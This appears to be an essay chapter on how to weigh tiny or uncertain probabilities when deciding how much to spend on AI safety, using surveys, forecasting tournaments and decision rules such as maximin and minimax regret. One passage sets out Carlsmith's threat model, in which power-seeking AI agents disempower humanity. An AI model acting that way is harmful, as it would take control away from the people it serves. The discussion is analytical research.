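Voting is a closer comparison. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would do $100 worth of good for each of 300 million people. The vote does $3,000 worth of good in expectation, although it almost certainly changes nothing. According to the table's figures, a $10 million grant to AI safety has the same 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A $1,000 donation has a chance 10,000 times smaller, but the stakes are much higher than in the election.

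Votes also differ from payments to a mugger in their combined effect. If a million supporters of a candidate stay at home because no single vote is likely to matter, the candidate may well lose, whereas if a million people refuse to pay a mugger, almost certainly nothing happens. One test of whether a long shot is like the mugging is to imagine that everyone in the same position takes it, and ask whether that would make a difference. A million donations of $1,000 would pay for the $1 billion programme in the table. AI safety passes the test if that programme would have an effect worth paying for, but the comparison with voting can't show that it would. People have seen votes decide elections, but nobody has yet seen safety spending prevent an AI catastrophe.

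Tarsney also compares donating to prevent extinction with voting. A candidate might already have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly. Similarly, humanity might survive or go extinct whether or not someone makes a given donation, and the donation makes only a tiny change to a probability that is itself quite large.

Most ways of avoiding fanaticism treat a tiny probability of an enormous outcome differently from a tiny change to a middling probability. Someone who uses tail discounting with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 ignores outcomes that are almost certain not to happen. But if AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, they don't ignore extinction, and lowering its probability by one in 100 billion counts in full. An upper limit on value limits how much better survival can be than extinction, but it doesn't remove the small change in probability either. Tarsney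 concludes that people who adopt these rules aren't necessarily any less fanatical than expected-value maximisers about small changes to middling probabilities, and he thinks nearly every practical case involves such changes.

A stricter rule would be to ignore any small chance of making a difference *oneself*. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the donor would see no point in giving $1,000 to AI safety, and a funder with $1 billion would be exactly at the threshold. The serious flaw in this rule is that a million donors who each followed it would give nothing, even if they all agreed that the $1 billion programme was worth funding. Philosophers call such cases each-we dilemmas, because each person follows the rule correctly but the group does worse by the rule's own standards. Kosonen discusses them at length and considers whether people should look instead at the difference they make collectively.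 In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that people who ignore tiny probabilities should still be longtermists.

### Where the argument depends on tiny probabilities

The case for governments to reduce catastrophic risk for the sake of people alive today does not depend on tiny probabilities. In Jones's baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP a year lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is about a 1 in 300 chance of saving everyone. Shulman and Thornley's package has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A government could ignore every probability below 1 in 10,000 and still fund both. Either proposal would be a mistake only if the estimates are wrong or the money would do more good elsewhere.

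The argument from future people does rely on tiny probabilities when it uses the very largest populations. A Milky Way full of digital minds might hold 10⁴⁵ lives. If survival guaranteed that future, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10³⁵ would be worth more than saving everyone now alive. But that future is far from certain. Newberry estimates the expected number of future lives at about 10³⁰. If that is right, the future with 10⁴⁵ lives has a probability of at most 1 in 10¹⁵, since a higher probability would raise the average above 10³⁰. A $1 billion programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 would then have at most a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of bringing that future about. These odds are like the mugger's, and they are as remote for a government as for a donor.

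Someone who ignores such remote possibilities can still value a long future. Suppose they count only a million years of human life on Earth, or 10¹⁴ people, and think it 50% likely if humanity avoids extinction now. The $1 billion programme then saves 500 million future lives in expectation. Spending the money on bednets would save 250,000 people, so AI safety still does 2,000 times as much good. With an average of 10³⁰ future lives, the programme would have saved 10²⁵. Nearly all of the astronomical total disappears along with the improbable futures, but AI safety remains far ahead. (The lead would be much smaller if humanity faced a high risk of extinction in every later century, as Thorstad warns.)

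Giving AI risk overriding priority means believing that any reduction in the risk, however small, outweighs any other good. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must reject this belief, but a fanatic can reject it too. Fanaticism requires only that for any chance of winning, however small, some possible prize would be large enough to justify the gamble, while overriding priority requires that humanity's actual future be valuable enough to justify every such gamble. If that future has a finite value, some reductions in the risk are too small to be worth a given sacrifice.

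Marginal priority can hold without fanaticism. In the example above, AI safety still beats bednets by a wide margin when the largest futures are excluded. If only people alive today count, it loses to bednets on the same figures because the programme saves fewer people in expectation, not because its chance of success is too small to count. Budget dominance is also possible without fanaticism, but a lead of 2,000 to 1 would disappear after less spending than a lead of 10¹⁹ to 1.

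The personal version of the rule can lead to different choices for a citizen and their government. Someone who refuses to gamble on a 1 in 100 billion chance might give their own $1,000 to bednets, where it has about a one in four chance of saving a life. They could still want their government to spend billions on AI safety, because the government's chance of changing the outcome is well above any threshold they would use.

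## How far the probability estimates can be trusted

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century is far too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging. But it is one philosopher's judgement, and other well-informed people put the risk anywhere from well below 1% to more than 50%. There are no past AI catastrophes to check these figures against.

### Surveys, tournaments and public statements

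*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the most widely cited figures, which come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked one group how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. It asked another group how likely the same outcome is to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to come from loss of control than from AI in general. The gap suggests that many researchers had no settled figure in mind and that the wording influenced their answers.

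The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 people took part, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

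In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers for slow and rapid AI progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares their overall figures with forecasts by four leading AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the 2023 survey question.

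| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, loss-of-control version | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| 241 AI models | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
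| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 5% |
| Four leading AI models | 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates add less evidence than they seem to. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to find out how far that skill carries over to less traditional questions. The 241 models also agreed far more closely than human experts do, with the middle 90% of their estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably learned from much the same writing, perhaps including the survey results, so their 241 estimates may provide little more evidence than one would.

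Some people at AI companies gave much higher figures in autumn 2026. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's 50% estimate had no date attached. Chivers reported that Christiano warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", without giving a number.

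These estimates cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. But they also reflect real disagreement. Hubinger's figure is at least five times the expert panel's 2% for 2050, even though it is for a worse outcome and a shorter period.

People who speak out may also be more worried than their colleagues. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the gap is partly because the audience had chosen to attend. The public statements show that some people close to the technology are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

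### How earlier forecasts of AI progress fared

Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction, but we can score the same forecasters on nearer events. When the institute first reviewed its tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Over four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance.

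Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly so.

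There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters expected scores near 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, but the best systems reached only about 80%. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Underestimating AI progress matters because estimates of the risk depend on how fast AI improves. The median member of the 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters who keep expecting slow progress therefore have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk, perhaps several-fold. But someone who is right about AI's capabilities can still be wrong about whether it will kill people. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term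 risks, so their records give little reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give these estimates no weight. They say a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and it can't justify a burdensome rule, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly, with a number that nobody can explain. They don't object to forecasting as research.

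They think there are only three ways to defend a probability to a sceptic. One is to point to a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. Extinction from AI doesn't have one. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

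Researchers can also estimate a probability from a well-tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. This method works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event, whereas the danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them.

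Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement and a good record on other questions. Those judgements vary widely. In the tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12%, while a superforecaster at the 25th percentile put it so close to zero that the estimate didn't show on the graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, but never goes below 1%, and so vastly overestimates the rarest events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to show reliably that F is better.

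Those totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If all the questions were about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, since roughly five of the events would happen while G expected ten. Testing people on rare events is therefore hard but possible. Such a test still couldn't show that someone who forecasts floods or bank failures well also forecasts AI takeovers well, so the lack of comparable cases is a much better objection than the difficulty of scoring.

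Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rules also encourage high guesses, because under one common rule a forecaster who gives an event zero probability can never recover if it happens. If governments must listen to anyone, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer superforecasters to AI experts. That advice looks weaker now that superforecasters have done worse than experts on questions about AI.

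### Why governments can't avoid estimating

A government still makes a policy choice if it ignores AI risk because nobody can estimate it. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, spending $10 billion on AI passes a cost-benefit test if it lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A government that accepts the test but refuses to spend the money is acting as if the spending would lower the risk by less than that. Because it hasn't stated this estimate, others will find it harder to challenge.

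Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". But a policy that has to be worth its cost even if the risk is negligible gets no credit for reducing the risk. The requirement therefore has much the same effect as assuming that the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One commenter on their essay replied that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident of that either. (Some rules for choosing policies do without probabilities altogether, but they need other assumptions.)

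Forecasts can be useful even for events with no close precedent. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators still insisted that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that people can revise a rough estimate as evidence arrives, and that others can hold them accountable for it. It doesn't prove that anyone can forecast an AI takeover, because the Metaculus forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from.

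Evidence might also narrow the disagreement about AI. *Why They Disagree* compares the arguments of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks people can manage the risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Both questions are factual, and events may settle at least the one about speed.

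Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures are personal judgements and that a government shouldn't present them as measurements. This is a strong objection to banning something on the basis of one contested number, but a weaker one to funding research, which restricts people's freedom far less and may produce the missing evidence.

Another commenter pointed out that people couldn't tell from even a reliable estimate of the risk how much a policy would reduce it. People can compare deflecting an asteroid with doing nothing. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing" about AI would mean.

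### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can only give the right probability if the argument behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which used the safety of particle colliders as an example. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

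The calculation supplies only *P*(*X* given *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a 0.1% chance that their argument contains a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of error adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The estimated risk should then be about 10,000 times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

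Allowing for error lowers a high estimate. Suppose someone calculates a 50% chance of extinction from AI, but there is a 50% chance that their argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1%, or 25.5%.

In both cases someone has to guess how high the risk would be if the argument is wrong, but the guess matters much more when the calculated risk is low. Raising the guess from 1% to 10% makes the collider estimate ten times as high, while the AI estimate only rises from about 25% to 30%. This makes very low estimates of AI risk hard to defend. If someone argues that the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and a 1% risk in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people should allow for such errors, but add that no model can be used to estimate its own chance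 of being wrong, so the final number will always be partly a guess.

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives a reason to think that one leading argument for AI risk is unsound. The argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six steps: it becomes possible to build powerful AI agents by 2070; people have strong incentives to build them; safe agents are much harder to build than ones that only look attractive; some of the unsafe ones seek power over people; they disempower all of humanity; and this is an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 26% if each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, but under 5% if each has a 60% chance.

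Thorstad objects that although power would help an agent reach almost any goal, it doesn't follow that the agent would disempower humanity to get it. Money helps people reach their goals too, but most people don't rob banks, because they also care about other things. Defenders of the argument would have to show that AI systems will lack such scruples, and Thorstad thinks they haven't done so.

Thorstad supports the objection by reporting that GPT-4o refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act. But the argument does have a gap, which should lower confidence in any figure that comes from multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps. The gap doesn't reduce the risk to zero, since AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways, for example if people used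 it as a weapon.

### Adjusting an estimate towards a prior

Estimates of how much good a project does can be wrong in the same way as estimates of risk. In 2011, when he was comparing charities at GiveWell, Karnofsky argued that donors should correct for this by combining each new estimate with a prior, which is what they would have believed without the estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

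Suppose that both the prior and the estimate's error follow bell curves. Let *m* be the average value under the prior and *s* its standard deviation, a measure of how widely projects vary. Let *E* be the estimate and *e* the standard deviation of its error. The adjusted value is

*m* + (*E* − *m*) × *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

The next table shows value in multiples of bednets, assuming that the average project is as good as bednets (*m* = 1) and that *s* = 1. The middle row uses the earlier calculation in which AI safety did 33 times as much good as bednets.

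| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 33 | 33 | 0.09% | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1.001 |

Once adjusted for the prior, a careful estimate of 3 ranks well above a rough estimate of 1,000. If the likely error grows in proportion to the estimate, bolder claims are discounted so heavily that they rank below more modest ones. With this prior, no rough calculation about the far future could lead a donor to choose AI safety over a well-tested project that was even slightly better than average.

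But that result depends on the prior being a bell curve, which makes a project 1,000 times as good as bednets so improbable that any estimate of 1,000 is almost certainly a mistake. If the prior has a thick tail, such projects are rare but do exist. Suppose that out of 100,000 projects, 100 are 1,000 times as good as bednets and the rest are exactly as good as bednets. An evaluator gives top marks to all 100, but also mistakenly gives them to 1% of the ordinary projects, or 999. About ten out of every eleven top marks are therefore wrong. Yet the projects with top marks are about 92 times as good as bednets on average, so a donor should fund them.

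For AI safety, the adjustment depends mostly on how plausible it is that some projects do hundreds of times as much good as others. Tomasik's point that every project has side effects on the far future is a reason to doubt the most extreme ratios. A ratio of 33 is much less extreme, and only a very confident prior would reduce it to 1.03.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even if people overestimate as often as they underestimate, the cause at the top of a list has probably been overestimated. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose a funder compares 100 causes that are in fact equally good, and about a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be nearly 300 times too high. With only ten causes, it will typically be about 30 times too high.

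If every estimate is equally unreliable, the cause with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though probably not as good as it looks. But the ranking can change when some estimates are much rougher than others. Researchers have measured how many lives bednets save, but not how much safety research lowers the risk from AI. AI safety is therefore more likely than malaria prevention to rank first by mistake, so a funder should discount its estimate more.

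Comparisons between risks are more reliable when the same people estimate all of them, because someone who exaggerates one danger may exaggerate the others too. When the 2026 panel did this, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. So AI's high ranking doesn't come only from comparing the most worried AI researchers with calmer people in other fields. But the panel didn't estimate how much good extra spending would do, and guesses about that are the weakest.

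Overestimating the probability of a catastrophe weakens the case for a large AI safety budget more than the case for spending the next dollar on AI safety. In the earlier split between AI safety and global health, AI safety merited 40% of the money if its next dollar did 100 times as much good as global health's. If the true ratio were only 10, the next dollar should still go to AI safety, but AI safety's share of the money would fall to about 6%.

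## Choosing when probabilities are unknown

A government that trusts none of the published estimates of AI risk still has to decide how much to spend on it. The case for letting AI dominate other priorities usually multiplies a probability by an enormous stake, but economists and philosophers have also proposed rules for choosing with only a rough probability or none. Some of these rules favour a moderate budget, while others favour spending everything on AI.

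### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

People face risk when they know the probability of every outcome, as at a roulette wheel, and ambiguity when the evidence doesn't single out one probability. Greaves and MacAskill discuss Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on.

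Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision can't agree on the probabilities or can't justify any. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes a definition that covers both people who can list several plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood and people who know only that they don't know.

In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a better basis for the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years. But he thinks cases where nothing is known about the probability are rare, and that regulators can often at least give a range, such as "above 1% but below 5%".

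Knowing the limits on the benefits may also be enough to decide. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having wherever in that range they fall. This method fails when the possible results range from an enormous loss to an enormous gain, as they do with AI. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving the catastrophe out of the calculation could seriously skew the result.

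### Four rules and one budget

Suppose a government can spend a fixed budget entirely on AI safety, split it between AI safety and ordinary services, or spend none of it on AI safety. The table scores how much good the budget does in two cases. Ordinary services score nothing if the danger is real, because the people they help die anyway.

| | All-in | Mixed | No spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and spending works | 90 | 70 | 0 |
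| There is no danger | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Under **maximin**, the government chooses the policy with the best worst case. The worst scores are 20 for all-in, 60 for mixed and 0 for no spending, so it chooses the mixed policy.

**Minimax regret** compares each score with the best score available in the same case. If the danger is real, the regrets are 0, 20 and 90. If there is no danger, they are 60, 20 and 0. The mixed policy has the smallest maximum regret, at 20.

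**Ambiguity aversion** is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. A policymaker can apply it by judging each policy on its lowest expected score across a range of probabilities. If the danger's probability is between 5% and 50%, the lowest expected scores are 23.5 for all-in, 60.5 for mixed and 40 for no spending.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose **robust satisficing**, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If a score of 50 is good enough, only the mixed policy reaches it in both cases.

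Calculating expected value requires a probability. Moving from the mixed policy to the all-in policy gains 20 points if the danger is real and loses 40 if it isn't, so the move is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above two thirds. If the probability is below about 22%, the best policy is to spend nothing.

### Extinction-level stakes

A government that also counts future generations might multiply the first row by 10,000, so the policies would score 900,000, 700,000 and 0 if the danger is real. The second row stays the same, because without the danger future generations will exist whatever the government does.

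| Rule | Original scores | First row multiplied by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Mixed | Mixed |
| Minimax regret | Mixed | All-in |
| Ambiguity aversion, 5% to 50% | Mixed | All-in |
| Threshold of 50 | Mixed | Mixed |
| Expected value | All-in above 67% | All-in above about 0.02% |

A government's maximum regret is still 60 points for going all-in, but is now 200,000 for the mixed policy. A government that is averse to ambiguity would also go all-in, because that has the higher expected score even at the lowest probability in its range. It would prefer the mixed policy only if the range extended below about 0.02%.

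Giving up on probabilities doesn't stop one risk from dominating a government's budget, and it can make the problem worse. A government that maximises expected value needs some reason to think that the danger is more likely than 0.02%. Minimax regret removes that requirement so, as in Pascal's mugging, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster has a claim on the whole budget, but here there isn't even a tiny probability to dispute.

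The result also depends on how people measure regret. Mogensen and Thorstad note that analysts sometimes express it as a fraction of the best achievable score. On that measure, the mixed policy's regrets are 22% and 25%, and the all-in policy's are 0% and 75%. Multiplying a row by 10,000 doesn't change these fractions, so the government would choose the mixed policy whatever the stakes. But it would also treat losing a quarter of humanity's future as no worse than losing a quarter of an ordinary budget's benefits.

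Maximin is just as sensitive to what the scores measure. Here they count only the good that the budget does. If they measured how well the whole world turns out, the safe world's long future would add at least 900,000 points to every score in the second row. The worst cases would then be 900,000 for all-in, 700,000 for mixed and 0 for no spending, so all-in would be the maximin choice. Regrets and expected-value comparisons would stay the same, because every policy in that row gains the same amount. Most people who appeal to maximin want to avoid the worst state of the world, so this version is closer to what they have in mind.

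### What maximin ignores

Maximin compares options only by their worst cases. Sunstein imagines a new technology that, compared with a ban, would produce $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. Under maximin, the government would ban it. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive under certain conditions.

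The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, also limited it to situations where the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the rule guarantees them, and have other options that could turn out unacceptably badly. Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that gets you either $100 or a bullet and one that gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the extra $50 isn't worth the danger. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, which would exclude the mugger's.

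AI fits this description only partly. The worst case is unacceptable, but people who hope AI will cure diseases care a great deal about the gains. Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Funding safety research costs money and may cause some delay, while permanently banning advanced AI would give up far more, so fear of extinction can justify the research without justifying the ban.

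Economists have often objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would accept certain misery to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of something worse. Sunstein replies that this example includes a known probability, while maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. His reply works for pure uncertainty, but not where people know that a probability is small.

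Maximin also fails when every option could end in catastrophe. The table leaves out the case in which the danger is real and the spending achieves nothing. If all three policies score 0 in that case, they have the same worst case and maximin can't choose between them. If wasted spending also counts against the score, the scores are −60 for all-in, −20 for mixed and 0 for no spending. Maximin then selects no spending on AI safety because of a case in which no policy would have helped. Adding this row doesn't change the choice under minimax regret in either version of the table.

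Sunstein also imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic, all with unknown probabilities. It faces an equal number that are merely very bad, some with a 90% chance of happening. If the society followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first possible catastrophe and have nothing left for the very likely harms, or even for the second possible catastrophe.

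### When precaution is dangerous too

Avoiding one danger often means accepting another. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that anyone who tried to take precautions against every risk would have to reject every option, including doing nothing.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a proposed treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligent AI. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is extinction, whereas if they wrongly sign, they give up economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that stay out. Extinction is plainly worse, but the medical losses could include a great many deaths.

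Supporters of maximin used to cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops as good cases for applying it, but Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Heavy restrictions on the crops could have denied very poor people a cheap source of food. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting would be unwise. He accepts that people will sometimes take too many precautions.

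### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a more practical approach called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that planners test possible strategies against a very large number of futures and look for the conditions in which each strategy fails, instead of beginning with a best estimate of the future.

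Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example from climate policy, in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two. They modeled people and firms choosing energy sources, and picked 1,611 sets of assumptions to represent the range of plausible futures. They varied the five assumptions that mattered most and measured each policy's regret. The combination did better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either the technology became much cheaper as more people used it or people learned about it by adopting it.

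The researchers also mapped which probabilities would favour each policy. A government can use such a map without agreeing on an exact probability. In the original budget example, it would only have to judge whether the probability of danger is below about 22%, above two thirds or in between. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that some judgement of this kind is unavoidable, because policymakers can't weigh real trade-offs using scenarios without estimates.

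In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend an AI strategy that is similar in spirit. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Their advice is about which measures to choose, and it is compatible with a large or small budget.

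Robust decision making seems to let the user set the threshold for a good enough outcome, and that threshold can determine which policy is chosen. With a threshold of 65 in the original table, each policy passes in exactly one case, so the rule can't choose between them. With a threshold of 20, the all-in and mixed policies pass in both cases.

Mogensen and Thorstad nevertheless draw on voting theory for a reason to prefer "good enough" to "best". Suppose 60% of voters want a combined climate policy and 40% want only a tax. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax wins. If people can instead vote for every policy they find acceptable, both versions can get 60%. Similarly, if we treat each plausible probability as a voter, a policy that is acceptable under most of them can beat one that is best under a few.

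But counting probabilities like votes may bring back the single probability that the method was meant to avoid. If every probability of danger from 0% to 100% gets equal weight, the average is 50%, and a government could have assumed that figure from the start. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the set of probabilities can describe one imprecise opinion, rather than a list of candidates, one of which is correct. They aren't sure that this reply will persuade people. They find the objection harder to answer when analysts count possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

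### Cluelessness

In the examples so far, people know what each policy would achieve in each case. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know almost nothing about what their actions will achieve, because most of the consequences lie in the distant future. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

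Ordinary actions have large unforeseen effects too. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children they have. Those children affect everyone after them, so the effects don't fade over time. They also won't cancel out exactly. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total will typically be around 100 units from zero.

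The unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady cancel out in expectation, because not helping her could just as plausibly lead to a future dictator as helping her could. Greaves therefore thinks that people can ignore such effects and decide based on the foreseeable ones.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle contradicts itself when applied carelessly. If you know nothing about a book's colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks a restricted version must still be right, since doctors and scientists rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials.

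Greaves is more worried about **complex cluelessness**, in which people have good reasons to expect large long-run effects in each direction and no agreed way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria with bednets may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign charities may also make people less likely to demand better health services from their own governments. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

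Greaves suggests that someone in this position might rationally hold a set of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise credences, instead of a single one. Under the **maximality rule**, which Mogensen considers plausible, such a person should prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected value under every probability in the set. Mogensen compares bednets, which save a child for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. If the long-run effects are unclear enough, a donor who wants only to do the most good needn't prefer either charity.

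### Are AI safety and ordinary policies comparable?

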